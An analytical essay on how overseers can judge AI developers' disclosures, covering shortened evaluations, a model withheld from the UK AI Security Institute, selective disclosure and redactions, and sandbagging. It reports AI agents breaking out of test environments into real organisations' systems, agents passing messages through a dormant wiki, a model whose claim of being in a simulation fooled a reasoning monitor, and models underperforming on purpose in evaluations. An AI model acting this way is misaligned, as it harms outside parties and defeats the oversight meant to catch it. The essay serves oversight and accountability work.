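In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, while some had been given six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

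METR got access to o3 about three weeks before the model's release and cautioned that it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time. Three weeks is 15 working days, which is not far below the 20 that the EU Code later treated as appropriate for most tests, though a few days would be.

OpenAI's explanation may well be true, since automated tests do run faster, but a shorter test also lets OpenAI launch sooner. An overseer could check the explanation by keeping its access after the release and continuing to test. If two more months of work turn up nothing important, the short test was probably good enough, but if they turn up a dangerous capability, the test was too short and efficiency doesn't explain why. Evaluators can also help by publishing how many days they had.

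### The UK institute and Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic launched a model without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. The most likely explanation changed considerably over the next six weeks, so the case shows how much an observer could justifiably conclude at each stage.

Anthropic had released the model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, but only approved partners can use Mythos, whose safeguards are designed for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

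Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the launch announcement as describing the model as "only available to a set of US organisations". Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. These statements suggest that foreign organisations would have to wait, but they give no evidence of Anthropic's attitude to being tested.

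On 9 September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to the institute, though it had given access to similar American bodies. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Several outlets followed that day, and some implied a motive, as Ruberry (2026) did in the headline *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. All of this coverage relayed the Financial Times report, so it counted as one source.

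There were grounds for suspicion. On 4 August, four weeks before the launch, the institute had published a report on worrying behaviour by the previous model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) later recounted that in nine of 43 test runs, the model had gone beyond the scope of a security exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. A company might well want to avoid another such report. Anthropic had also launched the new model anyway, and the institute had tested OpenAI's new Astra model around the same time, which suggested that American companies could still share models with Britain. On 10 September, The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that Anthropic had still not explained its decision.

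But an innocent explanation was already public. In June the White House had issued an executive order. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the order envisaged a voluntary preview of certain models for the US government before any other trusted partner. Days after the order, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a security flaw. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the restrictions ended on 30 June. In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

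Anthropic's earlier conduct was also evidence against the idea that it was hiding from the institute. Its system card for Mythos 5 had included the institute's finding that the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a critical review by the Norwegian research centre Simula, cites this finding. A company determined to avoid the institute's criticism would probably have left the finding out of the card.

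On 9 September, an observer could justifiably say that Anthropic had withheld the model, launched it anyway and given at most a partial explanation. Those facts justified asking the company whether anyone had told it to withhold the model, and treating the missing British test as a gap in the evidence about Mythos 5.1. They were not enough to say that Anthropic was avoiding scrutiny.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg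 the next day, so this account had better support than the first. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

If the request reached Anthropic before its launch, the missing test is very weak evidence about the company's motives. Sincere and strategic developers would both usually do what their government asked, especially a government that had restricted their models three months earlier.

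The official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", which is hard to reconcile with the institute's test of Astra. The request may have come after that test began, or the White House may have applied the policy less consistently than the official said. An observer could reasonably think the request was the main cause without being certain.

An American review explains why the institute had to wait, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't make customers wait too. Anthropic could have delayed the launch until both governments had finished, though it would have lost some sales. Officially, the request was not an order. Quartz (2026) reported that a White House official had said in July that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", but CNBC's sources disputed how voluntary the arrangement was.

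Anthropic could also have said more at the time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more open in June, when the government asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Altman shared the plan with employees in a memo, which leaked, and said OpenAI had told the government that this was not its preferred long-term arrangement. The memo was meant for staff rather than the public, and in September OpenAI was as quiet as Anthropic. Either company may have had reasons to stay silent, such as a request for confidentiality. But if Anthropic had said in a single sentence that the delay was not its choice, it would have avoided much of the suspicion, and the institute would have known whom to lobby.

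On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported the White House's request and still described Anthropic as having "declined to submit" a model for the second time in a month. The second case was presumably Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had launched on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, added that the change left American developers free to share models with Britain before release. On 12 October, the UK government announced that the institute would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was "very confident" about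 testing the latest models but cautious about how long the arrangement would last.

The reversal suggested that there had been a request to reverse, which made it more likely that the request had caused the delay. It also meant that the request could no longer explain further delay. If Anthropic or OpenAI withheld a model from the institute after 12 October without a new reason, an observer could treat that as much stronger evidence of avoidance than anything that happened in September.

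The only later sign in this case is modest. On 23 October, Anthropic published its own study of the August incident alongside an independent report on the institute's website. That suggests the two were still working together on an embarrassing subject, though it doesn't show that the institute had gained access to a new model.

Outsiders can seldom compare how much access companies give. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind had given it for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic's refusal became news because somebody told a newspaper about it. A developer that had never offered the institute anything might have attracted no attention.

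### Incidents found late

The Claude test incidents of 2026 differ because Anthropic apparently didn't know for months that there was anything to report. During security exercises, Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

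Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a timeline of the company's review and disclosure. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, though it had still not managed to reach one of the three organisations when it published its account on 30 July.

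Almost all of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the intrusions. It then moved fast, taking three days to notify the victims and six to tell the public. Nobody outside was about to expose the incident, since the two organisations Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

The delay was longer than Anthropic first thought. In a September follow-up, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. It also gave METR wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend.

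The follow-up was more critical of Anthropic than the original account. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' values. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed, and that their behaviour showed recklessness and biased reasoning. A company using delay as a tactic would have had little reason to reopen the story two months later.

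The months of ignorance were still not harmless, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, when the January and April incidents were already in its records, and customers and overseers judged those models without knowing about the incidents. The company benefited from not knowing, even if it never meant to. Anthropic conceded that it would have found the problem sooner if it had checked internet connections beforehand and monitored the tests as they ran. By the standard for objective good faith, a developer that tells others its tests are contained should have checked that they are.

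### A duty to look

Reporting deadlines mostly start at discovery, so they do little to prevent developers from discovering incidents late. Suppose two developers have the same incident on 1 January. One reviews its records every week, finds the incident on 7 January and, under a 15-day rule, must report it by 22 January. The other never reviews its records and learns of the incident from a journalist in July. It can report up to 15 days later and still meet the deadline. If it never learns of the incident, it doesn't have to report at all, and its record will look better than the first developer's.

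What counts as discovery is also open to interpretation. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, reports that OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security breach and only later concluded that it belonged to a broader pattern of misbehaviour by its models. A company acting in good faith might know about an event for weeks before realising what kind of event it was, but a less honest company could deliberately delay reaching that conclusion.

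One remedy is a duty to detect, which would require developers to look for incidents as well as report them. A model for this is American health-privacy law, which treats a data breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence, so the reporting deadline can start running before the organisation is aware of the breach. Under a similar rule, Anthropic's deadline for the earliest incident might have started in January. Signatories to the EU Code are asked to track serious incidents, partly through outside sources such as press reports and research papers, but those sources would not have helped here because nobody outside the company had noticed anything.

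It is hard to decide how much diligence is reasonable. Incidents look easy to find in hindsight, but even Anthropic's deliberate search of 141,006 runs missed one. Anthropic also tested whether its newer automated monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that claim as true. A regulator would probably have to require specific steps, such as reviewing the network logs of every security test within a week, rather than punish any failure to find an incident.

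A duty to detect incidents could also backfire if a developer responded by keeping fewer records, so it would need a matching duty to preserve transcripts. It would also help to treat incidents leniently when a developer finds them by searching its own old records, much as prosecutors go easier on a company that reports its own offences. Otherwise, a developer that suspects a past incident is safest if it doesn't look for it.

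Until such a duty exists, an overseer can ask every developer how many test runs it has reviewed, by what method and how recently. The answers help the overseer judge a developer's statement that it has found no incidents, which is reassuring if the developer has searched millions of transcripts but close to worthless if it hasn't searched any.

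## Selective disclosure

Selective disclosure means giving an overseer true information chosen so that the overall picture is misleading. A developer can do this even if it meets every deadline.

The developer in the earlier example runs twelve tests of whether its model helps with biological weapons and reports only four. If it scores each test from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, and the scores spread evenly, all twelve will average about 0.5, the four safest about 0.81 and the other eight about 0.35. If it reports the four safest, an overseer that knows there were twelve tests can allow for the selection. An overseer that thinks there were only four will badly overestimate the model's safety, even though every score it read was correct.

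Selective disclosure differs from lying, which would mean telling the overseer that there were only four tests. It also differs from lawful confidentiality, in which a developer might openly withhold transcripts because they would help someone build a weapon, not because of what the overseer might conclude from them.

Good faith is harder to judge when a developer reads an unclear reporting duty narrowly. If the law requires reports of "serious" incidents, the developer may honestly think an incident wasn't serious, or it may have picked whichever reading lets it stay silent. It helps if the developer tells the overseer which reading it is using, because the overseer can then disagree.

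### When silence implies bad news

According to the unravelling argument in economics, companies can't hide bad results just by keeping quiet. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose four developers test their models for safety and get scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30. They can withhold their scores but can't publish false ones. If a developer publishes nothing, an overseer assumes its score is the average, 60.

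1. The developers with 90 and 70 publish, because the overseer would otherwise assume 60.
2. The overseer now knows that a silent developer scored 50 or 30, so it assumes 40.
3. The developer with 50 publishes, because 50 is better than 40.
4. Only the developer with 30 is still silent, so the overseer knows its score exactly.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises the general result that every firm ends up disclosing. If the argument holds, an overseer can treat silence as bad news without judging motive. A court, by contrast, usually draws an adverse inference from lost emails only after finding that a party meant to keep them from its opponent.

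But the argument needs three strong assumptions: the overseer knows that every developer has a result, publishing costs nothing, and nobody can fake a published score. In the Stanford lecture *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith calls information that meets the last condition "hard". An audited account is an example, and a test result that an evaluator can reproduce would be another.

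### When there may be no result

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting scholar Ronald Dye asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. He questioned the assumption that everyone has something to disclose, and in his model investors can't tell whether a silent manager has a forecast. A silent AI developer may likewise have no result, because it never ran the test or the test broke, and it would struggle to prove this. A developer with a bad result can therefore pretend to have none.

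A small example shows how much it can hide. Let results be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, with higher meaning safer, and let q be the probability that a developer has a result. Developers withhold any result below some threshold t, which follows from what the overseer infers from silence:

1. A developer has no result with probability 1 − q. The overseer's best guess about its model is then 0.5.
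2. A developer has a result and withholds it with probability q × t. Those results average t/2.
3. The overseer's estimate for a silent developer is the weighted average of the two: [(1 − q) × 0.5 + q × t × t/2] / [(1 − q) + q × t].
4. A developer whose result is exactly t does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this estimate must equal t.
5. Solving for t gives t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q.

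| Probability that a result exists (q) | Developers withhold results below (t) | Probability that a silent developer is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

When only half of developers have a result, about seven in ten of those who stay silent are not hiding one, and silence lowers the overseer's estimate only from 0.5 to 0.41. But if nearly all developers have a result, those who stay silent are usually hiding a bad one.

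A duty to test therefore raises q, which reduces how much developers can hide even if they don't have to publish anything. The overseer must be able to check that the tests took place, or it won't know that q has risen. A duty to search for past incidents would have the same effect on incident reports.

An overseer can also estimate q from a developer's habits. A company that published a biology score with each of its last five models almost certainly has one for the sixth, so a missing score should worry an overseer more than a missing score from a company that has never run the test.

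In the table, every developer with a bad result hides it. If half of all developers instead publish whatever they find, and q is 0.8, the probability that a silent developer is hiding something falls from 0.55 to 0.42. But a strategic developer can now hide any result below 0.37 rather than 0.31, because the overseer is less suspicious of silence when fewer developers use it to hide bad results.

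### When publishing is costly

Smith also covers a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia, in which the audience knows that a company has information, but publishing it harms the company. Suppose every developer has a result, and publishing it does as much harm as losing 0.15 on the safety scale. A developer will then withhold any result below 0.30. At exactly 0.30, publishing leaves it with 0.15, which is also what the overseer would assume if it stayed silent.

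In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye applies similar reasoning to companies that hold both trade secrets and ordinary information. When releasing some information would reduce a company's value, a gap in its disclosures may conceal a trade secret rather than bad news.

The commercial harm from disclosing a result comes mostly from competitors learning about it, so it largely disappears when a developer shows the result to an overseer in confidence. An overseer can accept trade secrets as the reason for a gap in a public report and still be suspicious of the same gap in a confidential one.

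*Silence is Safest* considers another reason for keeping quiet, which is that a company may not know what its audience wants. If AI is greatly speeding up a developer's research, that may impress investors but alarm regulators. The developer might then prefer not to say how large the speedup is, even though it isn't clearly bad news.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR worked on estimating that figure at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and Anthropic's use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data.

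Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR calling the access "unprecedented". The access included benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, which outsiders rarely see.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

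The main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that these had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

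METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a redaction statement, which is an evaluator's account of what the developer removed and how much it mattered. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It let METR publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

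METR had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. If METR couldn't have disclosed the redactions, readers would probably have taken the benchmark index for its main evidence and judged the conclusion by it. The disclosure also in effect sets q to 1 for the redacted material, because everyone now knows it exists.

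The redacted evidence still isn't necessarily the most alarming. Anthropic has given a plausible downside to publishing it, so the unravelling argument doesn't fully apply. Mowshowitz thinks METR implied that it had a stronger case than it could publish. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

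Redactions have usually mattered less in METR's work. METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had removed from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of the redactions affected its conclusions or tone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

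The subject may explain why November was different, since competitors can learn more from how a company speeds up its research than from whether one of its models misbehaves.

### Who may see the redacted evidence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends showing evaluators safety-related material that the company doesn't publish. Anthropic says some of this material would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

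In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues against relying on this too much. She works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity, before the November assessment came out. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider can verify, and she thinks nobody can develop safety standards while everyone depends on judgments they can't inspect.

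An accountant can vouch for a company's cash balance without publishing the bank statements, because another accountant would reach the same figure. But informed people could interpret METR's redacted evidence in several ways, so more readers would probably improve the conclusion. This is a good case for letting a second evaluator see the evidence, though it doesn't show that Anthropic should publish it.

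A committee of British MPs has also asked for the full report. Its chair, Liam Byrne, made the request in a letter to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December and refused to provide either the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). She said the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

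Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing the material, but said this didn't rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

Byrne is right that competitors would learn nothing from a document that stayed confidential, so the letter's reason is better grounds for refusing publication than for refusing the committee. Anthropic could reply that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, or that MPs lack the technical staff to interpret the evidence. Both would be reasonable concerns, and Anthropic could address them by offering a supervised reading with an expert present. If it refused again without giving a reason that covers confidential access, the second refusal would be stronger evidence that it was managing the committee's conclusions.

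### The August risk report

As part of the same work, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

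METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess. But a reader who sees "not yet" will probably imagine a comfortable margin, when the estimate was 1.97 with a fair chance that the true figure was over the threshold. An overseer could call the effect selective disclosure to the public, whether or not anyone at Anthropic intended it.

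The omission may have had practical consequences. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. People outside the company could hardly have raised that possibility if they thought the figure was well short of two.

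However, Anthropic did not mislead METR or try to hide the figure from it. Anthropic gave METR the private version, including the sentence that made the public version look too confident, and let METR publish the comparison.

### OpenAI's incident reports

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 raises a different problem, because the missing information concerned an event the overseer may not have known about. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, which it also disclosed publicly in July.

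In an earlier incident, RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, suspended new registrations for four days in May and removed more than 500 malicious files. On 11 September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026), OpenAI then confirmed that its systems had used the site, but said they had done so only to get internet access for harmless tasks and to gather public information.

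A week later, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report about RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said it had been unable to confirm the researchers' claim that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) considers why OpenAI had apparently not told RubyGems about the attack. Either OpenAI had failed to find the incident in its own records, even after the Hugging Face breach gave it a reason to look, or it had found the incident and decided not to tell RubyGems. Willison thinks both are bad, but the first suggests poor monitoring, and only the second is selective disclosure.

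These are the two reasons for silence in Dye's model, and an outsider can't tell which one applies without knowing when somebody at OpenAI first connected its agents with RubyGems. OpenAI said it was still investigating how its agents behaved during training, which fits the first reason but doesn't rule out the second.

OpenAI had confirmed its involvement by 12 September, so ignorance can't explain its silence after that date. Under the EU Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report other serious harm to property. When the Commission's spokesperson confirmed that there was no report, the five-day deadline had passed but the fifteen-day deadline had not. Whether OpenAI was late therefore depends on whether the incident was serious and, if so, what kind it was.

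In a third incident, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* relays a Reuters report that the Commission had confirmed a filing but wouldn't say when OpenAI sent it. Until the conflict is resolved, the incident shouldn't count for or against the company.

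### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Euractiv notes that it isn't entirely clear how severe an incident must be. The Hugging Face breach seems to be the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents, so Euractiv suggests the company may be reading the duty rather narrowly. A four-day freeze on registrations was serious for RubyGems, but it is less clear that it was serious under the Act, particularly if OpenAI is right that its agents collected only public information.

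It is also unclear which models the duty covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the duty begins once a developer has put a model on the market. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* also points to an exemption in the Act for testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI says the main cause of the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it never released. If this reading of the Act is correct, OpenAI may have had no duty to report either incident, and its report on Hugging Face went beyond what the law required.

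Herbosch and Bastians consider the Hugging Face incident reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. That would be strange, since a developer's most capable models are often ones it hasn't released yet.

California's law is clearer but narrower. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident that injures nobody can still count if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls and did so in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is excluded. A developer could therefore lose control of a model that then damages another company's systems, and not have to report it to the state.

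OpenAI has made a similar point about the industry. According to PYMNTS, citing Reuters, the company said there is no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by models during training, testing or use. This is fair, but a company doesn't need an industry standard to tell the victim of an incident that its agents were involved.

When the duty to report is unclear, a missing report is weaker evidence of bad faith. Suppose a sincere developer would formally report a borderline incident with probability 0.4, and a strategic developer would do so with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio of a missing report, sincere to strategic, is then 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, which is only weak evidence of bad faith. If the law clearly covered the incident, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.6. The ratio would then be 0.05/0.4, or about 0.13, which is strong evidence of bad faith. A clearer definition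 of reportable incidents would help an overseer judge developers' motives and would also bring in more reports.

On these facts, OpenAI's missing report is weak evidence that it was trying to mislead the AI Office. Its report on Hugging Face is also weak evidence of candour, because the victim knew about the breach and OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. For the same reason, the Justice Department's voluntary disclosure policy gives less weight to a disclosure made when exposure is imminent.

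On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of models behaving in unintended ways and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. This was an improvement, but it came five days after outsiders exposed the RubyGems incident.

The AI Office has since used its powers to request more information from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the requests on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) recounts that the Office had found that the documents each company volunteered were insufficient. The requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

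The Office applied the word "insufficient" to both companies, and the word doesn't mean misleading. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. If it does, a company that is asked a specific question has little room to stay silent. It has to disclose what it knows, refuse openly, or risk a fine for an incomplete or misleading answer.

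### Four questions about an omission

These cases suggest four questions that an overseer can ask about anything a developer leaves out:

1. Does the overseer see what the public does not?
2. Did the developer declare the omission?
3. Would the missing information change the conclusion?
4. Do the developer's omissions all lean one way?

The most important question is whether the overseer can see what was withheld from the public, because most good reasons for secrecy don't apply to a body that can keep a secret. Anthropic's redactions look much better by this standard because METR read an unredacted version.

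An evaluator can't always tell whether it has seen everything, because even one working inside the company depends partly on the developer to tell it which files to look at. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey about the use of its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that METR saw some of this evidence only through other work with the company, and did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

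Declaring an omission lets others challenge it. Byrne could ask for METR's missing evidence only because METR had said it was missing. An evaluator that has seen the full text can also tell the public about the omissions. In March 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) summarizes the redactions in the public version.

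Vague wording is harder to catch than a redaction because readers can't see that a caveat has been removed from a sentence. An overseer with access to both the full and released versions should therefore compare the wording of the main claims as well as check the redactions.

An omission can matter even when the developer's conclusion is correct, because the conclusion may be right for reasons the developer didn't give. METR (2026) found in May that the February report's evidence was not enough to show that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, partly because of its own tests. An overseer in that position should accept that the model is safe enough but give the developer little credit for showing it.

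OpenAI's omission could have affected the AI Office's conclusions more directly. If the Office knew only about Hugging Face in July, it could have treated the breach as a single accident. The RubyGems incident two months earlier would have suggested that the problem was more general and that fixing one test environment wouldn't solve it.

Whether a developer's omissions help or hurt the company is evidence of motive, if there are enough of them. If omissions were equally likely to do either, five would all help the company only about 3% of the time, but two would both help it 25% of the time.

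METR found one slip in each of two Anthropic reports, and both slips made the situation look safer. One was the August wording, and the other was in the February report's survey summary, which counted a missing answer to one question as negative. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and a miscounted answer looks more like carelessness than strategy.

Anthropic has also volunteered plenty of information that hurts it. In the August report it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. It also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million contractor chats over about eleven months, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* found the report moderately reassuring for this reason, if one presumes that the company isn't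 "silently omitting the worst of it". A strategic developer might well admit to several moderate failings to make readers think it had admitted to everything, so the admissions are stronger evidence of good faith once an evaluator has searched the records and found nothing worse.

An overseer can learn little from whether the omissions in incident reports favor the developer, because nearly every incident is bad news for the developer, so omitting it helps. The overseer can instead compare the incidents the developer reported with those that came out some other way. If the developer reported the serious incidents and left out the minor ones, it was probably applying a threshold, even if the threshold was too high. If it reported only the incidents outsiders already knew about, its silence about the rest looks much more like deliberate concealment. Both explanations fit OpenAI's reporting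 so far, because the Hugging Face breach was both the more serious incident and the harder one to hide. An incident that was minor but already public, or serious but still secret, would help distinguish them.

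## Understated results in safety evaluations

A developer can hand over every result on time and still mislead its overseer if the tests made the model look weaker than it is. Developer sandbagging means deliberately causing an evaluation to understate what a model can do. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests in a similar way. In 2015 it admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected official tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. The deception came to light after researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the road.

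Nobody has shown that any AI developer discussed here did something similar. Low scores also have several innocent causes, and an overseer should consider those first.

### Why a score can be too low

*AI Sandbagging*, a paper on language models, defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation and notes that either the developer or the model may have an incentive for it. In model sandbagging, the model underperforms on its own initiative, and the developer may know as little about it as the overseer. Weak elicitation involves no strategy and happens when testers are too rushed or unskilled to get the model to do its best.

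An honest result can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) reports tests on simulated attacks on computer networks. The main model, gpt-5-thinking, solved none of them without hints, while a smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, solved one of them twice. OpenAI thought the likely reason was that the larger model typically produced shorter runs. If so, its score partly reflects how long it kept working, and it might have done better if prompted to work longer. A developer trying to hide weak elicitation would not have published both the odd result and this explanation.

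Too few attempts can also make a model look less capable than it is. In the same tests, an older system, ChatGPT agent, solved one scenario once in 30 tries, though it had failed all 16 tries when OpenAI tested it earlier. A model with a 1-in-30 chance of success on each attempt will fail 16 times in a row about 58% of the time, so an honest tester who stopped at 16 would more often than not report that the model couldn't do the task.

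Researchers have looked for statistical ways to tell deliberate underperformance from inability. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) imagine an evaluation that adds up a model's danger scores over a series of tasks and withdraws the model if the total crosses a limit. A model optimizing for release would have an incentive to hold back as its total approached the limit, while a model that lacked the ability would not. They built a test that uses only the sequence of scores, without looking inside the model, and tried it in simulations of simple decision-makers. It may work much less well on a real language model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team tried to identify which models were underperforming, and its first attempt got all but one of them wrong.

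If experts with good access can't reliably tell whether a model is underperforming on purpose, an overseer shouldn't assume that the developer can. A developer that reports a misleadingly low score may itself have been deceived by the model.

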